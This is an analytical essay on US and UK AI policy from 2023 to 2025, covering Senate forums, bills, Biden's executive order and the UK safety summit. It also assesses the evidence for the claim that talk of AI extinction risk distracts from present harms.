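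In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared fear of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That did not happen, and she thought halting physics research would have been a mistake. She still wanted policymakers to prepare, and proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. It would develop tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and plan what to do if somebody built it.

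The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with greater energy for billions of years without harm, and there is no similar evidence about machines more capable than people. Russell said at the forum that people could be sceptical of the risk if they knew how to control such a system, but nobody there claimed to know.

Speakers at the doomsday forum also discussed near-term harms. Okezue Bell, president of a technology group called Fidutam, argued that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into larger dangers. Schumer and his three co-hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, wrote in their summary that several speakers said work on short-term problems would build the means to deal with long-term ones. This view opposes the distraction claim, and it came from people who could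 have argued for their own issue alone.

### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, midway through the forums and two days before the UK's AI safety summit. Brookings' *How Congress can secure Biden’s AI legacy* summarises several of its provisions. Sorted by concern, the main ones were:

- **Catastrophic risk:** Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training runs and share safety test results with the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Other provisions dealt with AI-assisted weapons and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.
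- **Near-term harms:** Agencies had to give landlords, benefits programmes and federal contractors guidance on preventing discrimination by algorithms. The Labor Department had to write principles for employers, and the Commerce Department had to work on labelling AI-generated content. Biden also asked Congress for a privacy law.
- **Use and growth of AI:** Agencies had to plan their own use of AI, make it easier for foreign specialists to come to the US and start a pilot programme giving researchers access to computing power.

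Biden could cover all this in one document partly because he didn't need floor time or 60 votes in the Senate. The document had many provisions on near-term harms, but most of them directed agencies to write guidance. The reporting rule, which addressed catastrophic risk, had more legal force because it relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and placed duties directly on AI developers.

A later president can also easily undo an executive order, as President Trump did with this one on his first day in office in January 2025. A few days before Biden signed it, Schumer had told *The Washington Post* that "the only real answer is legislative".

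### Counting the bills and hearings

By 20 October, Covington had counted more than 30 AI bills in that Congress and nearly three dozen hearings since January. It described 14 of the bills as examples of targeted legislation. The table sorts those 14 by main purpose.

| Main purpose | Bills | What they would have done |
|---|---:|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 2 | Assess AI's threat to biosecurity; keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control |
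| Near-term harms | 5 | Label AI-generated content; restrict or label AI in election advertising (two bills); study job losses; let people appeal against automated government decisions |
| Research, defence and government use | 7 | Give researchers computing power; train federal managers; appoint AI officers at agencies; buy AI-enabled security products |

More of the 14 bills addressed near-term harms than catastrophic risk, but half were mainly about developing or using AI. Covington reports progress only for bills in that half, of which three had passed a committee and one had passed the House by 393 votes to 4. The bill that passed the House was about a defence partnership with Australia and the UK and mentioned AI among other technologies.

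Covington's list focuses on bills with support from both parties, so it underrepresents discrimination. It leaves out the Algorithmic Accountability Act, for example, which Democrats reintroduced in September 2023. This gap also shows how little Republican support the issue had.

Lenhart found two kinds of bills on speculative risks. Some set a clear limit, such as the ban on autonomous nuclear launches. Others would have created commissions and task forces or required agencies to study a danger, and some of these called for work the executive branch was already doing. Neither kind would have required an AI company to test a model before releasing it. The Blumenthal-Hawley plan went much further, but as of October its sponsors had only promised to turn it into a bill.

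According to the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023), extreme fears of "superintelligence" had dominated many congressional hearings on AI, sometimes with references to science fiction. R Street, which favours light regulation, argued that such talk led to sweeping proposals like licensing, which attracted the press and left less time for practical ideas that could pass.

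Chamber of Progress' *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) used an AI topic model, software that sorts text by subject, to analyse testimony from 28 hearings. It found that Republicans were much more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were much more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour. At the start of the year, lawmakers played deepfake audio and discussed a new federal agency. By the end, they were examining specific harms and favoured rules that varied by industry and level of risk.

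Chamber of Progress is a technology industry group whose corporate partners have no vote on its positions. It still had reason to welcome the trend, because many technology companies also wanted rules tailored to each industry. Its summary gives no figures for how much each subject came up. R Street offered no count at all, and it wrote before the year's last hearings.

Other evidence fits the Chamber's account better. Covington's examples include hearings on patents, civil rights, the government's use of AI and competition with China. In June the House Science Committee held a hearing titled "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation in the National Interest", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. R Street's description fits the Judiciary subcommittee's second hearing, in July. Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified, and Blumenthal suggested that superhuman AI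 might be only a couple of years away. That hearing got a lot of press coverage, so someone who followed AI policy through the news could easily have thought it was typical.

### What witnesses told Blumenthal's subcommittee

The Judiciary subcommittee held six "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all 15 hours of testimony. She grouped statements by theme and asked which ideas about AI senators took up from the industry.

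Leach lists 21 witnesses. Eight worked for technology companies, and she labels two more, Marcus and Bengio, as both academic and industry. Three came from the media industry. The rest were mainly academics and former employees of AI companies, with one state election official. None came from a union or a civil rights organisation. Leach says that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and at one point she puts its share at ten of 16, but by her own list it was at most ten of 21, or 13 of 21 if former employees are counted.

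Leach found three stories that recurred across the hearings. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said his company's tools might one day help cure cancer but could not yet do so. Blumenthal later mentioned curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. If the benefits are that large, present harms seem worth accepting, and a proposal to withdraw a harmful product seems to oppose medical progress.

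Another story was that nobody could stop AI. William Dally of Nvidia said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush. He spoke of the pause as something that would or wouldn't happen by itself, although he chaired a subcommittee that could have drafted a bill to impose one.

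Leach calls the third story AI nationalism. Rijul Gupta, who ran a deepfake detection company, contrasted America's market-driven regulation with China's state-driven and Europe's rights-driven approaches, and warned senators against copying China. Montgomery asked for "precision regulation" that would not hinder innovation. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy. Once lawmakers accept that light regulation is the American way, supporters of a strict rule have to answer the charge that it is foreign as well as the usual objections to its cost.

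These stories weakened the case for each camp's remedies. They made a pause, which people worried about extinction wanted, look impossible, and strict limits on harmful uses look expensive and un-American. Leach is concerned mostly with present harms, including discrimination and environmental damage. She blames the industry's hopes, rather than fear of extinction, for obscuring them.

Her study has weaknesses. She set out to examine industry influence, did the coding alone and gives examples without saying how often each theme occurred. Some examples fit her argument poorly. She counts Russell's estimate that AGI could be worth $14 quadrillion as praise for AI, but he had signed the pause letter and called the sum a "magnet" pulling developers forward. That pull also helps explain why they would be hard to stop. The stories didn't prevent Blumenthal and Hawley from proposing a licensing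 agency, which most of the industry disliked. But a licence lets development continue under supervision, so a senator could support one and still think AI inevitable.

### The 2024 roadmap

After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. Five months later, on 15 May 2024, the four hosts published their conclusions in a roadmap, which contained no bill. Fortune (2024) reported that the senators had "punted on AI regulation".

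The working group's largest recommendation was for federal spending of "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress had set up. The sum was annual, and the four senators could only encourage the Appropriations Committee to provide it, so some critics were wrong to call it a $32 billion pledge.

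On most other subjects, the roadmap encourages committees to "consider", "explore" or "review" issues. Its wording on bias is especially cautious. It "acknowledges that some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", meaning that a system may disadvantage one group without anyone intending it. It then suggests that committees look into how AI affects groups differently, "both positively and negatively".

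Catastrophic risk did little better. Roll Call found only one mention of existential risk in the roadmap and its accompanying material, in the summary of the doomsday forum. The roadmap does have a few related passages, but none committed the Senate to a safeguard. It asks committees to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and base a policy on the answers. It also asks them to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, and notes that AI could increase the threat from bioweapons.

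The senators used their firmest language on harm for near-term problems that both parties already wanted to address. They supported a strong federal privacy law and asked committees to write legislation on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They were more tentative about other deepfakes and about companies' duties to protect children.

Technology companies largely welcomed the roadmap for its light approach to regulation and its spending, as Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported. Civil society groups were mostly disappointed, according to statements collected in Miller and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024). Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed to tenant screening errors that disproportionately harm Black and Latino people, and said the roadmap barely acknowledged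 such risks. The law professor Spencer Overton noted that the word "bias" appeared three times, twice in the appendix. The AI Now Institute's directors called the forums a "stalling tactic". Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was less critical, calling the roadmap a small first step.

A coalition published a rival document, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). It reports that 41% of forum participants had ties to the technology industry, which matches Miller's figures for the first six forums (44 of 108). It also recommends that Congress pass laws in eleven areas, including racial justice, immigration, competition and climate change, but not loss of control over AI. The coalition blamed corporate lobbying and Schumer's closed process for the neglect of present harms, and did not accuse people worried about extinction of taking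 up the Senate's time.

The roadmap also disappointed people worried about extinction. Mitt Romney and three other senators had proposed in April 2024 that a federal body oversee the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. After the roadmap came out, Romney complained that the US had still taken no regulatory action on such dangers. The Center for AI Policy objected in *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* that companies still had no binding duty to prevent a catastrophe. Since both sides made the same complaint about the roadmap, it is hard to argue that either had won the Senate's attention at the other's expense.

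Schumer replied to critics that the roadmap was meant to inform committees, and he hoped they would produce bills that could pass by the end of the year, according to Lawfare. No broad statute followed, but Congress did enact narrower AI provisions. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* identified 147 enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, 111 of them in annual defence bills. In a second analysis, the Observatory found that most of the 147 ordered studies, supported research or brought agencies and experts together, and that very few placed concrete requirements on AI systems.

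### Why no broad law followed

If talk of extinction had displaced near-term harms, bills on those harms should have done worst where the two competed for the same legislative time, and catastrophic risk should have gained something in exchange. AI in elections is a good test because Schumer called it one of his highest legislative priorities and an election was approaching. Amy Klobuchar's bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates had bipartisan support. The Senate Rules Committee approved it and two related bills on the day the roadmap came out, but none became law. Bills on catastrophic risk did not take their place on the floor.

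R Street made the broader claim that attention to AI as a whole was crowding out a privacy law and rules for driverless cars. This is plausible, since the same committees handle all three subjects. But the main privacy bill had stalled before attention to AI surged. A House committee approved it by a large majority in 2022, and House leaders then did not bring it to a floor vote, partly because Californians feared it would weaken their state's law. Even if attention to AI later made a privacy law less likely, AI would have been competing with another subject, which would not show that one AI concern displaced another.

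Committee jurisdiction explains more. The working group wrote that AI did not fit within any one committee's responsibilities. Schumer tried to build agreement outside the committees, but only they could draft and approve the bills, so he eventually had to hand the subject back to them. Almost a year passed between his June announcement and the roadmap. Committees then had about seven months left in an election year, and Romney thought his own proposal was unlikely to pass because Congress moves "as slow as molasses". Senators may have learned a good deal from the forums, as Cynthia Lummis said she had from the first one, but the forums took up the months when public interest was highest.

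Republicans controlled the House and Democrats controlled the Senate, so any law needed support from both parties. In October 2023 the House removed Kevin McCarthy as speaker and took three weeks to choose a successor, during which it could pass almost nothing. The delay affected every AI bill, whatever risk it addressed.

Party division better explains what the proposals left out. The parties agreed more than usual on AI, and Young said in November that he had expected more disagreement at the forums. They agreed most about China. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to require companies to report certain investments in Chinese technology, including AI, although the measure was dropped in negotiations with the House. Discrimination was mainly a Democratic concern in the hearings that Chamber of Progress analysed. Senators who wanted a bipartisan document therefore had a reason to soften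 the passage on bias, and Overton suspected that they had done so. Some members of both parties wanted to address catastrophic risk, which helps explain the Romney and Blumenthal-Hawley plans, but neither party had enough of them to bring a bill to a vote.

Industry opposition is harder to measure because no broad bill got far enough for companies to defeat it openly. At the first forum, every speaker raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should regulate AI. Disagreements arose over particular remedies. IBM, which spent $5.6 million lobbying on AI and other issues in 2023, opposed licensing and wanted courts to hold companies liable for harm. Film studios withheld support from a draft bill against unauthorised digital copies of performers until its sponsors added more protection for free speech. Objections like these slowed bills on both near-term harms and catastrophic risk.

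Technology bills were also failing before anyone in Congress was discussing extinction from AI. In 2022, two antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies had bipartisan and White House support, and the companies lobbied hard against them. Schumer never brought the bills to the Senate floor.

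## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

While Schumer was planning his forums in the summer of 2023, several well-known AI researchers argued that warnings about extinction were already distracting lawmakers from harms AI was then causing. They gave little evidence for this. Other researchers have since looked for the effect in surveys, search data and newspapers, and mostly have not found it. But surveys and searches don't measure how lawmakers spend their time. The British government provides a better example of this distraction than Congress does.

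### What the critics said in 2023

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in June 2023 that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. Fast Company Middle East reported that she was also unimpressed by company leaders who signed letters calling for action, since few people had more power to act than they did. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said the science-fiction story distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, objected to ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones because it "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

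An editorial in the journal *Nature* that month took the same side and told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main complaints in the editorial. The first is that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

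These critics had different concerns. Raji worried about where people put their effort, Buolamwini about money and legislators' time, and Whittaker about what regulators think the problem is.

The critics also gave different explanations of how the distraction happens. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that misinformation and privacy hazards look trivial beside the end of humanity. In the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that institutions have finite attention and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a whole society can fixate on one danger. However, they worried mainly about attention being drawn away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, not from AI's present harms.

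The claim has persisted since the events of 2023. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence about smoking by calling for more research. He thinks the AI industry has found a new method, flooding the public with talk of possible future risks.

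### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues turned these complaints into a formal argument so that they could test each part:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future developments.
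2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this argument largely unsupported, though some of their counter-evidence is thin. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

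Their claim about investment is well supported. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT can explain both the money and the fear. Critics could reply that a warning about a product's immense power also advertises it. Even if that is true, investment does not use up a committee's time, so this effect adds little to the case that talk of extinction draws lawmakers' attention away from present harms.

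Swoboda and colleagues point out that many academics and civil society figures, not only executives, signed the 2023 extinction statement. Executives have also dominated policy discussions in other industries, including tobacco and energy, where companies played down the risks. The critics' best reply is that the subject of a meeting affects who gets invited. The people building a future model seem indispensable to a discussion of whether it might escape control, but a caseworker may know more than the head of OpenAI about why a city's software wrongly cut off someone's benefits. This reply doesn't depend on executives being insincere, but it needs evidence that different people would have been invited to discuss a different subject.

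On the third effect, Swoboda and colleagues say there is limited evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. They note that Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and that the company took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers' complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. Neither example is strong evidence, because a company has to respond to a scandal about its own product but can choose what its executives talk about the rest of the time, and agreements that silence employees don't show what executives tell senators. Swoboda and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that frightening lawmakers about the future is a risky way to avoid regulation in the present. The evidence on companies' motives is mixed, as their lobbying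 record shows.

The fourth effect matters most for legislatures. Swoboda and colleagues reply that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. Biden's executive order also covered bias, fraud and job loss. These examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms. A critic could answer that SB 1047 passed both chambers before the veto, and that a failed bill can take as much of a legislature's time as one that becomes law. To show that SB 1047 displaced work on present harms, the critic would have to name a bill on those harms that would have advanced without it.

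Premise 2 assumes that attention to future risks reduces attention to current harms. Swoboda and colleagues say that attention is not always zero-sum and that considering a very large risk may lead people to consider many smaller ones along the way. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan made a similar case in a 2023 *Time* article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that "some" distraction is possible and that the two sets of concerns can call for different work. For instance, removing bias and toxic material from training data makes sense as a response to present harms but may do nothing about a system that pursues the wrong goal.

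This reconstruction gives neither side a conclusive argument. Any one of the four effects might be enough to make the conclusion true, even if the other three don't exist. But all four could be real and the conclusion still false, because legislators might take the extra time from other subjects, such as farm policy. Most of the dispute is therefore about facts, and checking whether the premises are plausible can't resolve it.

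### Price's objection to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price criticized the *Nature* editorial on different grounds. He first replied to it with the historian Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). His later piece, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is so dangerous.

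Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged its rubber seals, killing seven people. Engineers had warned managers the night before the launch, but the managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

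He concludes that *Nature* needed overwhelming expertise to dismiss the warnings of scientists such as Stuart Russell, and that it had nothing comparable. He does not claim that the scientists are right, but he says that calling their warnings fearmongering was "little short of reckless".

If Price is correct, some displacement could be justified. When a hospital moves staff from routine check-ups to a suspected epidemic, few people would call the epidemic a distraction. Calling extinction risk a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than it gets, so anyone who makes that claim has to defend a view about the size of the risk as well as about where lawmakers' time goes.

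Price considers the objection that his rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is the weakest part of his case, since experts disagree widely about those probabilities and, unlike the shuttle's engineers, have no comparable failures to study. His rule also gives a reason to take a risk seriously but does not determine how many hearings it should get. Price wants institutions to work on short-term and long-term risks together.

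### Three experiments on the public

The best direct test of the contrast explanation is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

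Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each saw five news headlines with opening texts. One group's headlines were about existential threats, another's about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening texts in the style of *The New York Times*.

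Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was in the next ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the average effect of reading the existential headlines compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

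| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
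| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read headlines about existential threats thought AI more capable of causing such threats. On most measures, they did not become less concerned about immediate harms, and in the first study they became more concerned. In the third study, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing the immediate harms. They expected both to have roughly equal impact.

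The exception is the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harm fell by 0.42 points. The fall narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051), but it is what we would expect under the contrast explanation, in which bias seems less important to people who have just read about extinction. The third study was larger and did not reproduce the fall. The two results are hard to compare exactly, though, because the third study included no Britons and its participants rated every statement, while those in the second rated only one per category. The paper acknowledges the mixed evidence in its text but not in its title.

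The third study's reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the headlines' effect on the rated impact of immediate harm. The headlines could have caused a small fall that the study didn't detect, but probably not a large one.

The results are also limited as evidence about attention in two other ways. Participants read a handful of headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics were worried about months of coverage. The five headlines about extinction also didn't replace five about discrimination, because the control group saw no headlines at all. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of another story, and the distraction claim is about that competition. Participants could also rate both risks highly, whereas a committee chair has to divide limited time between them.

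When the University of Zurich announced the findings in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present ones. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions, funding and regulators an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

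When the paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, said he had been wrong to think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. The paper tested the effect on individual opinion, which he distinguished from the effect on groups that lobby for policy. He thought those groups had not been distracted either, because since Biden's order the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together. His change of mind is notable because he had less reason than most to welcome the finding, but his point about lobbying is his own judgement, which the experiments did not test.

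### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues draw most of their empirical support from a late 2023 analysis that looked for signs of displacement in new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and the history of environmental campaigns. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety camp, called each kind of evidence weak on its own.

The policy evidence was Biden's order and several bipartisan bills on subjects such as deepfakes and workers' rights. The Twitter evidence was that people known for work on present harms gained followers at least as quickly during the spring 2023 surge of interest in extinction as before it. Whittaker, Narayanan and the linguist Emily Bender each had a sudden jump in followers. Some of those followers may have come because reporters covering extinction quoted them as critics. That would be a benefit of the debate,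 though followers help a campaign much less than committee votes do.

Grants are a more concrete measure. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced they would give more than $200 million for work on current harms. These figures make a sudden loss of money unlikely. They don't rule out a slower loss, since foundations take months to approve a grant, and the organisations might have raised more if extinction had not been in the news.

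For searches, the analysis estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. A simplified version of the model is

$$Y_t = \beta X_t + \gamma A_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $Y$ is search interest in a topic such as copyright, $X$ is search interest in existential risk, $A$ is search interest in AI generally, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects $Y$. The subscript $t$ marks the period. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of $X$ on $Y$, measured in standard deviations. The equation includes $A$ because a new chatbot makes people search for everything to do with AI. Without $A$, that increase would look like interest in one concern raising interest in another.

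| Topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change in searches after the surge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |

An effect of 0.3 is modest, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. Most of the 14 estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Attention to extinction appears to have reduced interest in copyright and increased interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. The small negative estimate for AI ethics deserves more attention than it got, because its interval excludes zero and AI ethics is the field critics said was suffering. Searches for copyright and AI ethics still rose after the surge, which is compatible with the negative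 estimates if something else raised them by more than attention to extinction lowered them.

The causal model is too weak to support much of this. It gives the true effect only if nothing outside it affects interest in both topics, and many things could. On 16 May 2023, for example, a single Senate hearing put copyright, job loss and Altman's worst fears in the news. An event like that would make the two concerns seem to help each other even if they were competing. The model also assumes that interest in existential risk affects interest in the other topic, but not the reverse. Yet someone who searches for Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of extinction talk, may then search for existential risk. Also, most people who search for "copyright" are probably not thinking about AI.

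Interest in existential risk should lead people to search for researchers who work on it, so those searches offer a check on the model. The model estimated positive effects for Stuart Russell (0.3) and Max Tegmark (0.2), but a negative effect (−0.1) for Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. An error of that size is as large as the estimated effect for AI ethics.

The comparison with environmental campaigns was the least conclusive of the five. People who reject the distraction claim sometimes point out that hardly anyone accuses those who warn of climate catastrophe of distracting from habitat loss or overfishing. The analyst doubted that this proved much, because very few environmentalists care only about present harms, and those few do complain that climate change absorbs all the attention. Climate change may have distracted from air pollution, which contributes to about one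 in ten deaths worldwide. In an interview the analyst cited, Santosh Harish seemed to think it had not, because rich countries had brought their air pollution under control before they took up climate change. The analyst replied that this could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction.

### Opinion pages in Sweden

Newspapers are a better place to look for displacement than search data because editors have limited space. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched Swedish opinion pages from 2000 to 25 October 2023. Of the 318 pieces that mentioned AI, they kept the 74 that were really about it. Three readers divided up these pieces and recorded whether risk was part of each one's core argument. Risks counted as short-term if they were concrete problems, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, and as long-term if they were hypothetical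 or threatened humanity's existence.

Of the 74 pieces, 31 were about short-term risks, 11 were about long-term risks and 32 had no central argument about risk. The number of pieces rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, with the largest increase in those on short-term risks and a modest increase in those on long-term risks. The surge of interest in AI thus led to more coverage of present harms on these pages, in a year when extinction featured heavily in foreign headlines.

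Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces, and none was about long-term risk. Bruinsma and colleagues classify three as about short-term risks and most of the rest as making no argument about risk, though their figures for politicians add up to only 12. None of the pieces by computer scientists argued for long-term risk either. The pieces that did were mostly by people in mathematics, economics and philosophy, and one person wrote all four from mathematics.

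The sample is small and covers one country where, according to Bruinsma and colleagues, parliament had been relatively quiet about AI. Opinion pieces are also partly replies to each other. Moa Johansson, a co-author of the study, had helped write a piece in February 2023 whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", though someone else coded it for the study. The piece made the distraction claim and presumably counted as attention to short-term risk. If extinction talk provokes people who work on present harms to write pieces like that one, it creates attention to those harms.

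*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a larger automated analysis of news coverage, found that articles focused more on danger after ChatGPT's release and more often mentioned "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explaining them. A legislator who reads about unspecified danger could respond with almost any bill, so a count of alarming articles is poor evidence for either side.

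### The British summit and the institute that followed

The strongest evidence for displacement comes from the UK. In November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's four roundtables on risks, which covered misuse of the most capable models (including for biological and cyber attacks), unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society. Only the last was mainly about near-term harms, and it covered elections, crime, online safety and global inequality in a single session.

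The summit had a fixed number of sessions, so the roundtable on unpredictable capabilities took a place that could have gone to one on discrimination at work. Computer Weekly reported that trade unions and civil society groups called the event a "missed opportunity", partly because it favoured speculative risks over present harms. They also complained that it excluded workers and that big technology companies dominated it.

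The organisers had said at the outset that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses. They thought other international processes and each country's own laws were better places to deal with them. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to climate summits, which also put global warming ahead of local problems such as habitat loss. This defence is reasonable for engineered pathogens, which cross borders, but it works less well for bias, because a hiring model built in California can turn down applicants in Leeds. It also assumes that governments would take up the other harms at home.

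The discussions were less one-sided than the programme. The summary of the roundtable on loss of control says that current models "do not present an existential risk", but that nobody could rule it out for future ones. Participants in the roundtable on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, borrowed the language of people worried about extinction to demand attention for their own concerns, describing AI's known risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Participants in a later session on what national governments should do wanted governments to address existing and emerging risks together.

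A House of Lords committee also resisted the summit's emphasis. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee concluded in early 2024 that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. It still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. Its list of immediate problems included cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, but not discrimination.

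Sunak also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its original remit covered risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the original mandate. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

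A summit about catastrophe led to an institute, and 15 months later the institute stopped working on bias. The sequence alone does not show that talk of extinction caused the change, though it could be described as the final stage of displacement. The government's own reasons suggest a different cause.

Kyle's department wanted economic growth and national security. The UK government announced the institute's new name together with an agreement with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth, and a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the institute would study the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government had therefore dropped bias but kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also near-term harms and fitted a security agency. It had also removed the word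 "safety", which people worried about extinction had done most to popularise. If fear of extinction had been behind the change, loss of control should have been prominent in the announcement.

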